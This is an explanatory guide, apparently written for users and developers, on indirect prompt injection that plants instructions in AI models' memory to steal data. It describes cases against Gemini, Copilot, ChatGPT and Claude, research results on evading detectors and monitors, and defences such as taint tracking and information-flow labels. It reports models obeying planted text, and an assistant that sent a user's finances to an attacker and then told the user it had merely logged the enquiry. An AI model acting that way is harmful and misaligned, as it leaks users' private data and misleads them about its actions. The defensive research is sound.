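Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a similar attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents that can retain information between sessions. According to Live in the Future, a web page planted an instruction in the agent's summary of the session, and in later sessions the agent silently sent out the user's conversation history. A safeguard on a "save this" tool would not have helped, because the instruction entered memory through the summary.

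Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains Google's safeguard on the first step, which is that Gemini generally doesn't use certain sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted data. In February 2025, Rehberger showed that a document could get around this by making the save to memory depend on something the user would do later in the chat. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) records that the false data persisted across sessions. Google had already seen delayed instructions in an earlier data theft. Techzine reports that the company responded by restricting links in Gemini's replies but did not address the delay.

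The same weakness appeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. A user asked for a summary of a shared document, and Copilot ended the summary by asking whether it had been helpful. Any answer made Copilot save the planted instructions to memory. When the user later pasted a password into a new chat, Copilot displayed a preview that loaded a file from the attacker's server, with the password in the file's address. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and in March 2026 closed the route that carried data to the attacker's server (CVE-2026-24299).

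To keep memory and connected accounts apart, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connected account there, and from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connected account afterwards. A malicious file, which the user had to share only once, planted a memory entry that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before each reply. The addresses were in that email, so the restriction on addresses from memory didn't apply, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them, as described earlier. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December.

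Anthropic relies partly on the model's judgement. Its instructions to Claude forbid saving commands word for word, and Rehberger found it harder to plant instructions than facts in recent Claude models. In April 2026, he asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse an image that contained a puzzle. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that Claude saved false facts in 5 of 10 trials, including that the user was an astronaut. In all ten, its reasoning either mentioned a possible injection or questioned whether the facts belonged in memory. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 80%, but the results show that a model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue, much as OpenAI had two years earlier.

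Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the most recent case, describes three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. A link could open Copilot and run a question without the user pressing Enter, and Copilot's page-fetching feature could then send out data from connected accounts, including passwords in emails. The third flaw needed no such link. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could write to Copilot's permanent memory while the user received a normal summary. The usual responses to a break-in, such as changing passwords, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device, did not remove the entry.

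Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released server-side fixes on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists them as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited them. A fix for memory writes doesn't necessarily delete existing entries, so people who used Copilot before the fix should still check their saved memories.

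### How often one email succeeds

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how often an attack can plant false memories in an agent. They trained a small model, MemGhost, to write a single email for each false memory, without feedback from the agent under attack. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply gave no hint of this, and the memory changed an answer in a later session. MemGhost does not steal data, so the figures cover only the planting and its effect on later answers.

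The table shows the success rate on 56 held-out cases. In the first column of figures, the agent checks mail on a schedule. In the second, the user asks it to check. In the third, the user also asks it to report what it checked and did.

| Agent | Scheduled check | User asks | User also asks for an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude agent with Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
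| Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking OpenClaw for an account exposed the attack more than it prevented it. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed this. Asking is therefore an easy and useful habit for anyone who reads the reply. It doesn't help with scheduled checks, which are the most dangerous setting because the agent may send the user no message.

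Users have few other chances to notice a planted memory, because assistants normally hide tool calls and keep memory on a settings page or in a file that most people seldom open. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, exposed most of the attacks because it wrote its working notes into the chat. Agents that show less of their work are more pleasant to use but may make planted memories harder to spot.

The rates probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidates and kept only the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when they inserted the memory directly. They also started with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could stop it. But five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a reviewer who tried only those would have wrongly concluded that both agents were safe.

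Three existing defences also did poorly. A detector that inspected each email missed about 92% of the attacks. A monitor that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude agent. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text still saved the false memory 49% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the attack gets past these defences because saving a detail from an email looks like ordinary work. They recommend controls inside the agent, such as recording where each memory came from and asking the user before sensitive writes to memory.

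### Trojan Hippo: theft after a hundred harmless sessions

Piet and colleagues tested the complete theft on a simulated email assistant that could read and search a mailbox, and send, reply to and forward messages. They ran the assistant with each of the four memory designs.

In each test, the assistant read one malicious email at the user's request. It then went through up to 100 harmless sessions. Finally, the user raised one of five sensitive subjects (finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents) and shared the kind of detail people give when they want advice, such as income, medication or a licence number. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed the user's information to the attacker.

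An automated search repeatedly revised the attack email against a practice version of the assistant and kept the most promising versions. For each subject and memory design, the researchers tuned the attack on one case and measured it on four others with different names and wording. Each memory design had 20 test cases, so each case accounts for five percentage points. The table shows the attack's success rate after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence in place.

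| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100% | 60% |
| Indexed chunks | 85% | 80% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% |
| Fact extraction (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% |

The last row shows that nearly all of the thefts were due to memory. With Gemini, the attack's success rate was high immediately after the planting and did not decline over the 100 sessions. A planted entry doesn't become harmless with age, at least in designs that keep old entries.

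The individual figures are less stable than they look in the table. Across 20 shuffled orderings of the harmless sessions, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for indexed chunks and 33 for full history. A difference of five or ten points here is therefore a poor reason to choose one memory design over another. GPT-5-mini's low rate with an explicit list is more striking, but Gemini's rate with the same design was 85%, which suggests that the low rate is due more to the model than to the list.

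Piet and colleagues also tried the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5. The emails succeeded in 70% of cases with indexed chunks and 35% with full history, but in only 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0. An attack tuned for GPT-5 would probably do better, but the researchers did not run one because of the cost.

### Four defences and the step each blocks

**Storing only the user's messages** is meant to stop the instruction from entering memory. The software discards the assistant's replies and the tool results before saving, so the text of an email is never stored. Piet and colleagues could not apply this to the explicit list, because the model writes those entries itself and an injected instruction can influence them. The defence also trusts everything the user types, so if Ruth pastes a stranger's letter into the chat, it presumably counts as her own words.

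**Stopping all memory writes after the assistant reads untrusted content** is a broader way to block the same step. As soon as the assistant opens the inbox, the software blocks writes to memory until the session ends. This works with every memory design, however the email is worded and however long the instruction is delayed within the session. It would have stopped a delayed save like the one in Gemini if the software also treated shared documents as untrusted.

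**Shortening entries** to 80 characters is meant to disrupt retrieval. A long instruction is split up or loses its end, so a search may find the part about tax but not the part about sending mail. Typical successful attack emails were more than five times that length, but an attacker who knows the limit can write a shorter instruction. With the explicit list, Gemini still leaked in 85% of cases, the same rate as with no defence.

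**Blocking email from tainted sessions** lets a planted instruction into memory but stops private data from leaving by email. The software marks a session as tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and the mark stays until the session ends. Anything saved during a tainted session is also marked as tainted. While a session is tainted, the software refuses every call to a tool that sends email.

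The fourth defence reduced the attack's success rate to 0% with both models and all memory designs. The assistant must have read the malicious email before saving the instruction, so the entry is tainted. A later session has to retrieve the entry to act on it, which taints that session too. The software then blocks the sending tools, whatever the model decides. This guarantee covers only the tools on the list, which in the study were the three that send mail. In a real product, the list would also have to cover images in replies and page requests. The planted entry also stays in memory, and a false fact stored this way could still distort the assistant's advice.

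The table compares the defences. The success rates are ranges over the memory designs each defence works with, and the two utility columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with indexed chunks.

| Defence | Success, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success, GPT-5-mini | Utility, arithmetic mean | Utility, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 15–85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only user messages | 5–10% | 0% | 89% | 70% |
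| Write nothing after untrusted reading | 0–5% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Shorten entries | 20–85% | 0–15% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending from tainted sessions | 0% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

A few attacks on Gemini (one or two out of 20) succeeded even when the software kept the email out of memory. One attack succeeded with no memory at all, so the assistant may have opened the malicious email again in the final session.

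### Why a perfect defence can score zero for utility

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence in place. Piet and colleagues measured it separately for seven types of task, because one overall figure can hide the loss of a whole type. If *u*₁ to *u*₇ are the seven success rates, the two averages are:

arithmetic mean = (*u*₁ + … + *u*₇) / 7

harmonic mean = 7 / (1/*u*₁ + … + 1/*u*₇)

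The harmonic mean falls sharply when any one rate is low, and it counts as zero when any rate is zero. Storing only user messages, for example, left six types at 100%, but the assistant could recall its own earlier advice only 25% of the time. The arithmetic mean of these rates is (600 + 25) / 7, or about 89%, while the harmonic mean is 7 / (6/100 + 1/25), or 70%.

When sending was blocked from tainted sessions, four of the seven task types kept a 100% success rate, one fell to 95%, and two fell to zero. In one of the two that failed, the user opens an email and dictates a reply. In the other, the reply draws on something the assistant saved after reading mail. Both require the assistant to read the inbox and then send, which the rule forbids. The arithmetic mean of 71% suggests a moderate loss of function, but the harmonic mean of 0% reflects the complete loss of a basic function of an email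 assistant.

The paper predicted that a third type of task, writing replies that combine an email with facts from earlier, trusted sessions, would also fail. These tasks succeeded every time, presumably because the assistant could complete those test tasks without opening the inbox first.

The harmonic mean can be zero even when no defence has broken anything. Gemini with full history scored 86% and 0% with no defence. The 0% occurred because the context window had dropped the oldest facts before the user asked for them. The separate rates are therefore more informative than either average.

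How much a defence reduces the assistant's usefulness to a particular user depends on the tasks they give it. Piet and colleagues propose weighting each type of task by how often it occurs, and offer sample weights for several kinds of user. With indexed chunks and Gemini, utility for a heavy email user is about 90% with storing only user messages and 72% with each of the two defences that scored zero. For someone who mainly asks the assistant to remember things, utility is 91% with writing nothing after untrusted reading, 90% with blocking sending and 87% with storing only user messages. The weights are the researchers' guesses, since nobody has published data on what people ask such assistants to do, but anyone can substitute their own.

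Ruth answers clients' emails all day, so she would notice a block on sending within minutes. If her assistant stored only her own messages, she would mostly notice when she asked what it had suggested last week. Storing only her messages is therefore the better default for her, with sending blocked in sessions where she discusses her health or her own taxes and doesn't need to send anything.

### Writing and labelling memories

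A practical procedure can combine these defences and reduce their drawbacks. It begins with the software that writes to memory, because planted instructions blocked there do not have to be detected later.

The software can save a memory immediately if the user asked for it in plain words and no outside text has entered the session yet. In the Copirate post, Embrace The Red recommends automatic saving only when the user's original message clearly shows that they want it. A "yes" to a question that the assistant asked after reading a document doesn't qualify, since text in the document may have led the assistant to ask it.

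Once the assistant has read a web page, email, shared file or image in a session, the software should hold that session's new memories as proposals. Ruth then sees the exact text and source of each one in a separate window and decides whether to keep it. Unlike a complete ban on writing to memory, this lets her assistant learn a client's new address from an email once she confirms it. She could still approve a plausible false fact, so she should check anything that affects money, health or security with the person concerned.

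The rule has to cover every route into memory, including end-of-session summaries, inferred profiles and background jobs, such as OpenClaw's, that promote notes to a permanent file. If a job combines a trusted note with one taken from an email, the software should treat the result as untrusted.

It also helps to store facts in a fixed form, such as a name, a date or a preference from a set list. Anthropic's ban on saving commands is an instruction to the model, which may fail to follow it. A form with no room for a command doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Such a form also excludes users' legitimate standing instructions, such as "reply to my accountant in French", but those can go in a settings page that the agent can read but not change.

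Each entry should carry a label that the software writes and the model can't edit. A useful label records:

- the date and the session in which the entry was saved
- the outside sources that the session had already read
- whether the user typed the fact, approved it or never saw it
- the earlier entries from which a summary was made

These labels let someone who discovers a malicious email find every memory saved after the assistant read it. Otherwise, they would have to read the whole store and guess. The software should also log changes and deletions somewhere the agent can't write. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, memory actions in Microsoft 365 Copilot produced no entries in Purview, the company's audit system, so an administrator could not have determined when a planted memory was saved.

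### Reviewing memory for planted entries

A user should review the memory list about once a month, after working with a document from a stranger, and after any disclosure about the product. They should start with material that loads in every session, because a planted instruction there can affect any conversation.

The reviewer should check the assistant's memories on the settings page or in the stored files. Asking the assistant to list its memories is less reliable, because a planted instruction may influence the answer. The table lists warning signs from the cases above, with harmless explanations that the reviewer should rule out.

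| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An entry tells the assistant to do something when a subject comes up | Most memories describe the user and don't give orders | The user asked for a standing rule |
| An entry contains a web address, an email address or the name of a tool | Data needs a destination | The user saved a contact |
| Several entries date from the minute the assistant read a file | One source may have supplied them all | The user asked it to save details from the file |
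| The app shows "Memory updated" after a request for a summary | A summary doesn't require a save | Automatic memory picked up a real detail |
| A reply mentions logging or compliance that nobody requested | The assistant may have sent the conversation somewhere | The employer has set up such a process |
| A genuine memory has disappeared | The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot could delete entries as well as add them | The product merged or replaced it |

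The reply that mentioned logging comes from an example in the Trojan Hippo paper. The assistant emailed a company's finances to the attacker, told the user that it had logged the enquiry under compliance rules, and then gave sensible advice. A busy user might well overlook the sentence about logging.

A false fact, such as "The user's accountant has moved to a new firm," contains no suspicious command or address. It looks like any other memory, and only Ruth, or a label that traces it to a stranger's email, can show that it is wrong.

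### Removing a planted entry

The order of the steps matters, because an assistant that is still connected can go on leaking while its owner investigates.

1. **Stop the agent from sending.** Pause scheduled tasks and disconnect mail and other accounts. On a self-hosted agent, stop the program.
2. **Keep evidence.** Copy the suspicious entry, its label, the memory change log and the record of tool calls to a place that the agent can't read.
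3. **Find the source.** Look for the email, page or file that the assistant read just before the entry appeared. Remove it from everything the agent can reach, or the next inbox check may plant the entry again.
4. **Delete every version.** This includes the entry, the conversation it came from, and any summary or profile that draws on it. If the software keeps snapshots, restoring one from before the assistant read the source is more dependable than hunting for paraphrases, though it also loses the genuine memories saved since.
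5. **Work out what leaked.** The exposure began when the entry was saved. Everything the user discussed after that date may have left, along with anything in the accounts that the agent could search.
6. **Replace what can be replaced.** Change passwords and revoke tokens that appeared in those conversations. This limits the damage but, as CoSnitch showed, does not remove the memory.
7. **Test before reconnecting.** In a new session, mention an invented bank balance or diagnosis and check the sent mail and the tool log for any attempt to pass it on. An entry that responds to a different subject will not react, so a clean result is only partial reassurance.

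For conversations that would do the most harm if they leaked, Ruth can use a temporary chat in ChatGPT. Temporary chats don't use saved memories, so a planted entry isn't in the context window when she describes her epilepsy. She has to explain her situation again each time, which is tiresome but takes only a minute.

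## Judging how far training, filters and user approval help

Ruth can't hold every conversation in a temporary chat, and an assistant that never combined her private data with outside text would do little for her. Vendors therefore train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content, run classifiers that look for attacks, and ask the user to approve sensitive actions. These measures each make theft less likely but don't eliminate the risk.

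### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers train a model on tasks in which a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. They reward the model for finishing the user's task and withhold the reward if it follows the planted instruction. Over many such tasks, the model learns to give the developer's standing instructions the most authority, followed by the user's requests and then the contents of tool results. If an email contains a request for the user's bank details, the model may tell the user about it, but the email does not authorize the model to send them.

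People can't write enough varied attacks by hand, so developers also automate this work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that the company could fix their weaknesses before release. OpenAI built it partly because its newest models did so well on the common robustness tests that they no longer revealed much.

Training doesn't separate instructions from data, and a trained model can still misjudge unfamiliar wording. Willison describes a demonstration from August 2025 in which a support ticket referred to a login token by a harmless name. Cursor, a programming assistant, passed on the token at least some of the time. Recognising an attack isn't always enough to stop it either. Claude Opus 4.7 voiced doubts about false memories but still saved them.

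A model can also become too wary. *SecFid* distinguishes security (whether planted text took control) from fidelity (whether the model still treated that text as part of its material). If a user asks for a translation of customer reviews and one contains an instruction, the model should translate the instruction along with the rest. A model that drops it without saying so passes the usual attack tests but produces an incomplete translation. For Ruth, this could mean a summary that leaves out a client's request to disregard last month's invoice.

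### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

An input classifier scores each email, page or file before the main model acts on it. If the score passes a threshold, the software can remove the text, warn the model or stop the task. An action classifier examines the tool call that the model is about to make. Anthropic calls its input classifiers "probes", and its auto mode setting combines them with an action classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls.

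Choosing the threshold at which a classifier flags an email is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose Ruth receives 10,000 emails a year, ten of them malicious, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate emails. It would catch nine attacks and flag about 100 legitimate emails, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A higher threshold would give her fewer false alarms but let more attacks through.

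Input classifiers also have to recognise attacks written to look like ordinary correspondence. The EchoLeak email got past one such classifier, and most of the MemGhost emails got past another. Some instructions aren't in readable text. In October 2025, the browser company Brave showed that Perplexity's Comet browser could follow instructions hidden from human view in a screenshot. In August 2026, the security company Adversa reported a case involving the assistant Grok, which is further evidence that scanning static text can miss instructions.

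An action classifier is harder to evade in one respect, because the attacker has to disguise what the agent does as well as what it reads. But sending a tax draft to Ruth's accountant looks much like sending it to a stranger with a similar address, unless the classifier has her accountant's contact details.

### What the vendors' figures measure

Developers publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below are for models slightly older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and may not apply to those newer models.

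Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives attack results for several kinds of work. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the model follows the planted instruction. The safeguards in the last column are the input probes and, in the browsing test, the action classifier.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Source of the attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
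|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804, from public competitions | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten, 1.0% after 15 | Not part of the test |
| Programming, 40 scenarios | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Programming, stronger attacker | A similar program, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
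| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | Program tuned to the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Fixed set, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The attacks and scenarios vary across the table, so it doesn't show that programming is hundreds of times more dangerous than operating a screen. In the two programming rows, for example, a better attacker raised the success rate from 9% to 57% with the same model, scenarios and number of attempts.

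The first row's attacks come from contests run by Gray Swan, a security company. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in one such contest, and no model withstood them all. Gray Swan then kept attacks that worked on several models. Fable 5.1 resisted all of these when it worked through tools, the closest match to Ruth's email assistant, but 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts when it operated a screen.

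Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts on the same benchmark, the lowest of any other developer's model. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The test conditions differed, because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards, while the Claude models ran without their injection probes.

Fable 5.1 also did not answer every request itself, because the software passes a request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, when it triggers a classifier for dangerous biology or cybersecurity work. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests were passed on. All the successful attacks were among those requests, with none among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. A product is therefore only as resistant as the weakest model that may answer in it, so a reviewer needs to know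 which models those are. Handovers were much rarer outside programming, at under 10% of requests for tool and screen tasks in Gray Swan's benchmark.

The browsing row's zero successes in 110 scenarios are good news, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be almost 3%, even against attacks of the same kind. Other attacks may succeed far more often. In August 2026, a vendor hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Later that month, Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* a targeted attack on the same combination that succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small sample. The results can both be right, because the vendor measured an average over its scenarios and Rehberger looked for one attack that worked.

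According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness against indirect injection at 97.13%, which implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. The 99.99% it gave for direct injection has little bearing on theft from the user, because in those attacks the user is the attacker.

The measured failure rate of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average failure rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's own indirect prompt-injection tests, and notes that this counts attempts in test environments and doesn't estimate the chance of a real breach. On an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic’s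 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

Some published scores come from very narrow tests. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests only of connectors, using only attacks that OpenAI already knew. A percentage means little unless readers also know the kind of task, the number of attempts, which safeguards were switched on, and whether the attacker could revise the attack after seeing it fail.

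### Attacks revised against the defence

An adaptive attack is a test attack that someone revises to get past the particular defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Some defences added warnings to the prompt, some trained the model, and others filtered its inputs or outputs.

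The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues had a program propose an attack, run it against the defended model, keep what worked best and try again. This raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants together beat every defence they faced.

The study mostly tested single defences from research papers, whereas products combine several. Its attackers also had many attempts and could see how each one turned out. Its results therefore don't imply that nine in ten emails from strangers will defeat a current assistant. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own adaptive tests, noting that a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

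An attacker can practise on their own account with a popular assistant and send the victim only an attack that worked. For a widely sold product, tests in which attackers adapt to the defences are therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could do. Tests with fixed attacks are more useful for judging the risk from careless or automated attempts that reuse old material.

### What an approval prompt has to show

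An approval prompt pauses the agent before a sensitive action and asks the user to allow it. Unlike training and filters, it involves the user, who knows what the task was. It protects the data only if the user can see what the agent is about to do.

Suppose Ruth's assistant asks, "Send reply to Dana Mills?" Dana is a client, so Ruth clicks yes. But the reply might be going to an address that isn't Dana's, with a second recipient copied and last year's tax draft attached. To judge the request, Ruth needs to see every recipient's full address, the complete text and the attachments, and a warning if she has never written to one of the addresses before.

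The software should build this display from the actual arguments of the tool call. If the model writes a summary for the prompt, the text that misled the model may also shape what Ruth reads. Once she approves an action, the software has to carry out exactly that action and ask again if any argument changes. It should also reveal or remove invisible characters, for the same reason as in links.

Even a complete display of an action can fail to reveal a leak. Ruth would have seen nothing wrong with Copilot Cowork's messages to the user's own inbox, or with any single page that Claude opened in the Memory Heist. Approval suits a few actions that a person can read and understand, such as sending an email or sharing a file, but it does little to protect a research task that opens 100 pages.

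Users also pay less attention when prompts are frequent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who nearly always says yes may stop checking. Claude Code's auto mode, the default since August, has a classifier make these decisions instead, but wunderwuzzi warns that it is no substitute for running the agent in isolation and monitoring it.

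Older research on web browsers suggests that people heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but 33% of Firefox's. They clicked past fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. The two browsers' users may have differed, but the design of the warnings and the number of false alarms probably explain part of the gap in certificate warnings.

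An assistant that answers 30 emails a day for Ruth shouldn't ask her to approve each one. It could ask only when a recipient is new, an attachment comes from her private notes, or the text contains something from outside the email thread. She might then see two or three prompts a day and read them. But a dishonest client at a familiar address could receive some data without a prompt.

Besides asking for approval, some vendors tell users to watch for suspicious actions. VentureBeat reports that Willison considers this unfair to ordinary users. Watching also can't work for a task that runs overnight.

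### Modes that switch features off

A restricted mode removes some of the agent's abilities, so fewer decisions depend on the model or the user. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 for people at particular risk of attack, such as executives and security staff. In this mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of contacting the live sites. An attacker's server therefore receives no request, so it can't collect data that the agent puts in a web address or spells out through the links it chooses.

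At its launch, Lockdown Mode also removed images from ChatGPT's replies and switched off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user. Administrators chose which connected apps and which actions within them stayed available. The user loses live prices, bookings and long research tasks. Instructions in a saved page or an email can still distort an answer, and an app that can still send messages remains a way to send private data out.

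Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for developers, with no switch for the user. It builds on Willison's three conditions and lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

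The rule switches off different abilities for different tasks. When Ruth wants her inbox summarised, the agent has A and B, so it can't send anything, and its app must not load outside images. When she wants to compare software suppliers, it has A and C, so it can't read her mail or notes. When it sends reminders based on invoices she wrote herself, it has B and C, so it must not open incoming mail. Answering a client's email needs all three, so Ruth has to approve the reply.

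The rule has two weaknesses for a personal agent. Its exception relies on human approval, which has the drawbacks described above. It also counts properties separately for each session, so a developer could overlook untrusted text that the agent saved to memory in an earlier session.

### When a 99% success rate is enough

Willison holds that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will search for the 1% of attacks that work. He was responding to a September 2025 article in *The Economist*, which argued that people who build on language models should allow for faults and add redundancy, as Victorian engineers did with unreliable iron. Willison accepts the comparison for software in general but not for security, where an attacker deliberately looks for the remaining faults.

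Layering defenses can help because an attack has to get past all of them. If a model follows 5% of planted instructions and a filter misses 20%, multiplying the two suggests that only 1% get through. But this is valid only if the filter misses the same share of the attacks that fool the model as of other attacks, and Anthropic's figures show that this assumption is unreliable. Against the stronger attacker in the programming test, the probes let through about 23% of the attacks that worked on Fable 5.1, but about 81% of those that worked on Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on. In the screen-operating test, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1. A reviewer therefore needs a test of the whole combination against an attacker who adapts to all of it.

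The success rate a company can accept also depends on how many users it has. If one malicious email succeeds against 0.1% of assistants, Ruth's risk from that email is one in a thousand, which she might accept. A company with a million users who receive it should expect about 1,000 thefts. In practice, most emails would fail against every user and a few would work against many at once, which is worse for the company.

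The decision also depends on whether the loss can be undone and on how much useful work a firm limit would prevent. Layers may be enough for a low-value account that Ruth can quickly secure. Her medical letters need a firm limit, since a leak would be permanent and she rarely needs an assistant to read them and send email in the same session. Her work for clients is harder, because she wants the assistant to read their messages, consult her notes and reply. Unless she gives that up, she has to rely on a well-trained model, filters and a readable approval prompt. She can reduce what a failure would expose by giving the assistant only the notes for the client it is answering.

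## Tracking where information may flow within one task

When Ruth's assistant reads a client's message, consults her notes and replies, the protection from a trained model, a filter or an approval prompt depends on someone or something judging correctly. Information-flow control moves more of the decision into ordinary software, which enforces rules outside the model on where labelled data may go and what it may influence. Each label records who may receive a piece of data (confidentiality) and how far the system trusts its source (integrity). The software doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it applies the same rules to honest and malicious emails. The block on sending from tainted sessions in *Trojan Hippo* is a coarse version that uses one label for a whole session.

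### The theory behind labels

In 1976, Dorothy Denning described a lattice model of secure information flow. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and information may move from one class to another only if an ordering of the classes permits it. The ordering need not rank every pair. For example, data that only Ruth and her clinic may see is neither more nor less secret than data that only Ruth and her accountant may see. But any two classes must have a join, which is the least restrictive class that respects the limits of both. In this example, the join is data that only Ruth may see. Software can use the join to label anything made from two sources, so nobody has to decide case by case.

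*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes two classic uses of such an ordering. The Bell–LaPadula model protects confidentiality by preventing sensitive data from flowing to a destination that is not authorised to receive it. The Biba model protects integrity by preventing data from a low-trust source from influencing an action that requires trusted input. Theft by indirect prompt injection breaks both rules, because a stranger's text influences the decision to send private data, which then reaches someone who has no right to it.

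Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a stricter definition of confidentiality in 1982. Under non-interference, secret inputs must not change what an outsider observes. Write *s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ if two starting situations look the same to the outsider and differ only in their secrets. A system *P* satisfies non-interference if

*s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ implies *P*(*s*₁) ≈ *P*(*s*₂)

Suppose the outsider is Ruth's sister and the secret is Ruth's diary. The assistant meets the definition only if her sister receives exactly the same messages whether the diary is full or empty. Since the definition compares two runs, nobody can confirm it from the log of a single run. Testing may find two runs in which the messages differ, but ruling out every such pair requires a proof.

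### Rules for combining and sending data

For a piece of data *x*, let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read it. Let *T*(*x*) be 1 if it comes from a trusted source and 0 if someone untrusted may have written it. If the software makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

*T*(*z*) = min(*T*(*x*), *T*(*y*))

When an agent combines data from several sources, only people allowed to read every source may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the least trusted source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

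The rule for sending also has to consider the decision itself. Let *c* be everything that influenced the choice to send and the choice of recipient. The software lets *x* go to a recipient *r* only if

*r* ∈ *R*(*x*) and *T*(*c*) = 1

The data *x* does not have to be trusted. Ruth's agent can forward a stranger's email to her accountant, as long as the stranger's text did not influence the decision to forward it and the accountant is one of the email's permitted readers.

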